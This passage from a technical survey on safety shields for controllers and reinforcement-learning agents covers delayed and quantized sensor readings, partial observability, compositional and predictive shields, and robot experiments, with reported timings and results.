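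The time between decisions is easy to account for, because the shield can predict the state at the next decision, as it did for the braking car. Late readings are harder because the shield doesn't have the current state to predict from. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build shields for this case in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*. Their shield has the state from a few steps ago and the actions taken since then. These determine a set of states that the plant may be in now, and the next action must be safe for all of them.

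For the water tank with whole-number levels and safe levels 1 to 4, a shield exists if it receives the current level, but not if it receives each level one step late. After the valve opens at level 1, the tank is at 2 or 3, but the delayed reading doesn't show which. Opening the valve again could take the tank from 3 to 5, and closing it could take the tank from 2 to 0. Similar problems arise at the other levels. With safe levels 1 to 5, a shield exists even with the delay, but it never leaves the controller a choice.

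A strategy for the delayed game has to store the actions taken since the last known state. Adding them to the state multiplies the number of states by the number of actions for each step of delay. To limit this growth, the algorithm first solves the game without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it before the next stage.

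Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection, and the shield controls one of them. The model records each car's distance from the intersection in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, which gives about 1.1 million states. In the other scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk where there is a pedestrian. Each time step lasts half a second.

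| Delay | Synthesis for two cars | Synthesis for car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| none | not reported | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

With longer delays, the shield braked earlier. It also switched on and off several times in a single approach, because the worst case it guarded against often didn't happen. No test ended in a violation, but in the pedestrian scenario the car occasionally reached a state where the shield had no allowed action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to discretization errors, although they had overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking to keep the model conservative. A fully conservative model would have ruled out such states, so the guarantee applies to the game but not strictly to the simulator.

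Delay also reduces performance. In a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a delay of three steps, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps. When this shield replaced an action, it prioritized states far from any violation. Prioritizing states that would tolerate a long delay gave similar results but took more computation.

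### Rounded readings

An analog-to-digital converter with b bits divides a sensor's range into 2^b intervals and outputs only which interval the value is in. The controller has to choose an action that works for every value in that interval. These intervals resemble the grid cells used for the bouncing ball, except that the hardware determines them.

*Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (Mari, Melatti and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for generating control software for such converters. The method treats rounding errors as moves by an opponent instead of random noise, so its guarantee covers every possible sequence of errors. The plants it controls move in discrete steps, and linear conditions relate each state to the next.

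They show that no algorithm can decide for every plant of this kind whether a controller with rounded readings exists. Finitely many readings and actions allow only finitely many lookup tables, but checking even one table is a reachability problem on a plant with infinitely many states. A fixed sampling interval made synthesis decidable for rectangular automata, but it isn't enough for these plants.

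Their tool, QKS, therefore has three possible answers. It first solves a pessimistic game in which the environment may use any transition between cells. If the controller wins, its strategy also works on the real plant. Otherwise, QKS solves an optimistic version in which the environment helps the controller. If the controller can't succeed even then, no controller exists for that number of bits. If it can, QKS returns "unknown".

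The main case study is a buck converter, a circuit that lowers a 15-volt supply to 5 volts by opening and closing a switch. The software makes a decision every microsecond based on measurements of a current and the output voltage. It must handle variations of 25% in both the supply and the load.

| Bits per measurement | Width of a voltage interval | Cells | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
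| 8 | 0.031 V | 65,536 | 33 min | unknown |
| 9 | 0.016 V | 262,144 | 2 h 40 min | controller found |
| 10 | 0.008 V | 1,048,576 | 39 h | controller found |
| 11 | 0.004 V | 4,194,304 | 10 days | controller found |

Neither game settled whether 8 bits are enough. Computing the transitions between cells took almost all the time. Even at 11 bits, solving the game took less than five minutes. In simulation, the 11-bit controller reached the target voltage in 0.3 milliseconds and then kept the output's oscillation to about 0.01 volts.

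The requirement here is to reach the target voltage. This isn't a safety property, so the abstraction is harder to build. A plant that moves slowly through a cell may look as if it could stay there forever. QKS rules this out if some variable must rise at every step, or fall at every step, by at least a fixed amount while the plant is in the cell. A shield that enforces only safety doesn't need this check, because the plant can safely stay in a safe cell forever.

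The finished program is a chain of yes-or-no tests on single bits, so its maximum running time is known in advance. At 10 bits per measurement, a decision takes at most 40 tests. It will finish within a microsecond if each test takes at most 25 nanoseconds, and an engineer can check whether a given chip is fast enough before building anything.

The program is a controller, not a permissive shield, because it uses only actions that reach the target in the fewest steps of the abstraction. But the same idea works for shields. Corsi and colleagues use a newer kind of grid abstraction that also covers nonlinear plants. The resulting controller needs only the plant's current cell, so a sensor precise enough to identify the cell is sufficient. If a reading fits several cells, the shield has to account for all of them.

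### Different states with the same reading

A sensor may give the same reading in states that are far apart, whereas rounding makes only neighbouring states hard to tell apart. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a maze that notices a trap only after entering it. The agent doesn't know exactly where it started, and a move sometimes takes it two squares instead of one.

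The shield has to keep a list of every state that fits the readings and actions so far:

1. Start with all possible starting states.
2. After each action, replace every state on the list with all the states it may lead to.
3. Delete the states that could not have produced the new reading.

An action is allowed only if it is safe from every state on the list and also leads to lists from which the shield can continue. Having a safe action for each state isn't enough. The delayed tank had a safe action at level 2 and another at level 3, but none that was safe at both. By the same reasoning, a robot that detects obstacles with lidar would have to treat the gaps between its beams as possibly occupied.

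Updating the list requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The safety game is harder to solve because it now takes place on sets of states. The smallest maze in the experiments has 37 states, which form about 137 billion sets.

Carr and colleagues reduce this number by dividing the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze. Each part includes the states just across its border but treats them as end points. The method computes a separate shield for each part. At run time, it divides the list among the parts and allows only actions that all of their shields allow.

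| Environment | States | One shield | Shields for the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze with traps | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Rover with limited fuel | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Rover with limited fuel | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Escape from a faster robot | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Interception of a robot | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

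The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. According to the abstract, the method can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than other methods can, but the published sizes support a smaller factor. The largest environment solved with one shield has 10,368 states, and the largest of known size solved in parts has about five times as many.

Agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during training, while agents with either kind of shield committed none. The divided shields made learning somewhat harder. During training, 75% of runs with divided shields succeeded, compared with 90% with a single shield. After training, the success rate was 95% with both.

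The soundness proof for the divided shields shows that no allowed action leads directly into a bad state, but not that an allowed action always remains. The shield for one part may permit a step across the border into a state where the shield for the next part allows no action. The method is also limited to finite models. With real-valued states, the list would be an infinite set, and the shield would have to enclose it in a simpler shape.

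### Obstacles discovered on the way

Corsi and colleagues also combine small shields at run time, but they repair the combination when it blocks every action. Their robot moves among stationary obstacles and senses only a square area around itself. On the coarsest grid, this area has 400 cells. Any of them may contain an obstacle, so there are 2^400 possible arrangements, too many to prepare a shield for each.

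Before the robot starts, the method computes one shield for each cell, as if that cell were the only obstacle. When the robot sees which cells are blocked, it allows only the actions that the shields for all those cells allow.

Such a combination can fail, as the tank again shows. Suppose one shield keeps the level from falling below 1, and another keeps it from rising above 3. At level 2, the first shield allows only "open", because closing may lead to 0. The second allows only "close", because opening may lead to 4, so together they allow no action.

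The remedy is to run the finite algorithm on the combined shield, starting with the states that have no action left. For the tank, this correctly removes every level, since no shield exists for levels 1 to 3. Corsi and colleagues prove that if each small shield is the most permissive for its requirement, the result is the most permissive for all the requirements together. On a grid, this holds relative to the abstraction. The computation is faster than building a shield from scratch because the small shields have already ruled out many transitions.

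New obstacles may come into view as the robot moves, so the method computes a shield for the new view after every step. If the robot is outside the region where the new shield can guarantee safety, it keeps using the old one. Provided the obstacles don't move, this is safe because the old shield treats everything outside its view as unsafe and so confines the robot to an area whose obstacles are all known.

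The simulated robot has a position in the plane and a heading, and chooses among 85 combinations of speed and turning rate. Preparing the small shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Corsi and colleagues then compared combining these shields with recomputing the full shield on 70 random navigation problems. Both methods produce safe shields, but combining the small ones was almost always faster, by up to five times on the finest grid.

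Even so, updating the shield can take a few seconds, while the robot in the model makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A moving robot can't wait for the computation as a simulation can. The rule for keeping the old shield may solve this problem, since the old shield remains valid while the robot computes the next one. The robot would react a little late to newly visible free space, but it would stay safe. In some simulations the robot also got stuck, as the lidar-guided robot did.

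### Looking ahead for a better route

A robot may get stuck because its shield replaces unsafe actions without regard to the task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use a model of the environment to choose better replacements. Dyna-Q is a learning method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. Between real steps, it also trains on steps simulated by a learned model of the environment.

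Before each move, their shield checks whether the learned strategy stays safe for the next N steps. If it doesn't, the shield copies the part of the table for nearby states and simulates further practice there, replacing unsafe actions as it would in reality. The shield then checks the action that now looks best once more for safety before the robot takes it. The shield discards the copy each time because a blocked route may open later.

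Jin and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds that changed after training. In the first, new obstacles blocked the route the robot had learned. A shield that replaced every unsafe action with "stop" kept the robot safe, but the robot never reached the goal. Looking one step ahead was enough to find routes around the obstacles, which were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible. Looking two steps ahead reduced the excess length to 5% but increased computing time from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds per step.

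In the second world, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. The simple shield waited in front of it and happened to take the best route, but it would also have waited at a gate that never opened. The predictive shield took routes about 5% longer than the best, compared with 35% for an agent that had retrained with the gate closed at first.

Looking ahead makes these replacements more useful but does not make them safer, because the safety guarantee comes from a fallback controller that Jin and colleagues assume the user already has. Moving obstacles would make prediction much harder. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in either grid world.

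### Tests with physical robots

Recent work has brought run-time safety checks to robots with far more variables than a grid can handle. *CarryOn* (2026) adds a shield based on geometric checks to robots that handle objects. In one experiment, a physical robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way encountered an obstacle. On a simulated benchmark with two sets of 450 episodes, one control model had violations in 71.1% of episodes without the shield, 22.7% with it, and 49.8% with a competing method.

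The shield prevented many unsafe contacts but fell far short of guaranteeing safety. The share of episodes in which the robot completed its task without a violation rose only from 6.7% to 14.6%. In most of the remaining episodes, the robot avoided violations but didn't finish the task.

*FAITH* (2026) describes a test on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, whose angles and velocities alone make 58 variables. A learned filter corrects the robot's actions 50 times a second, using the nearest lidar point in each of 64 directions. If the filter predicts that no action is safe, it tries to minimize the worst expected harm, whereas a conventional shield would have no action to output.

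In the demonstrations, someone pushed the robot while it stood near boxes it had to avoid. After a lighter push, it recovered its balance without touching them. The tests were qualitative, with no statistics on violations, and errors in the learned filter rule out a formal guarantee. The lidar scans only ten times a second, so the filter uses each scan for five successive decisions. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would cover 10 centimetres between scans, and *FAITH* doesn't measure how much such delays affect safety.
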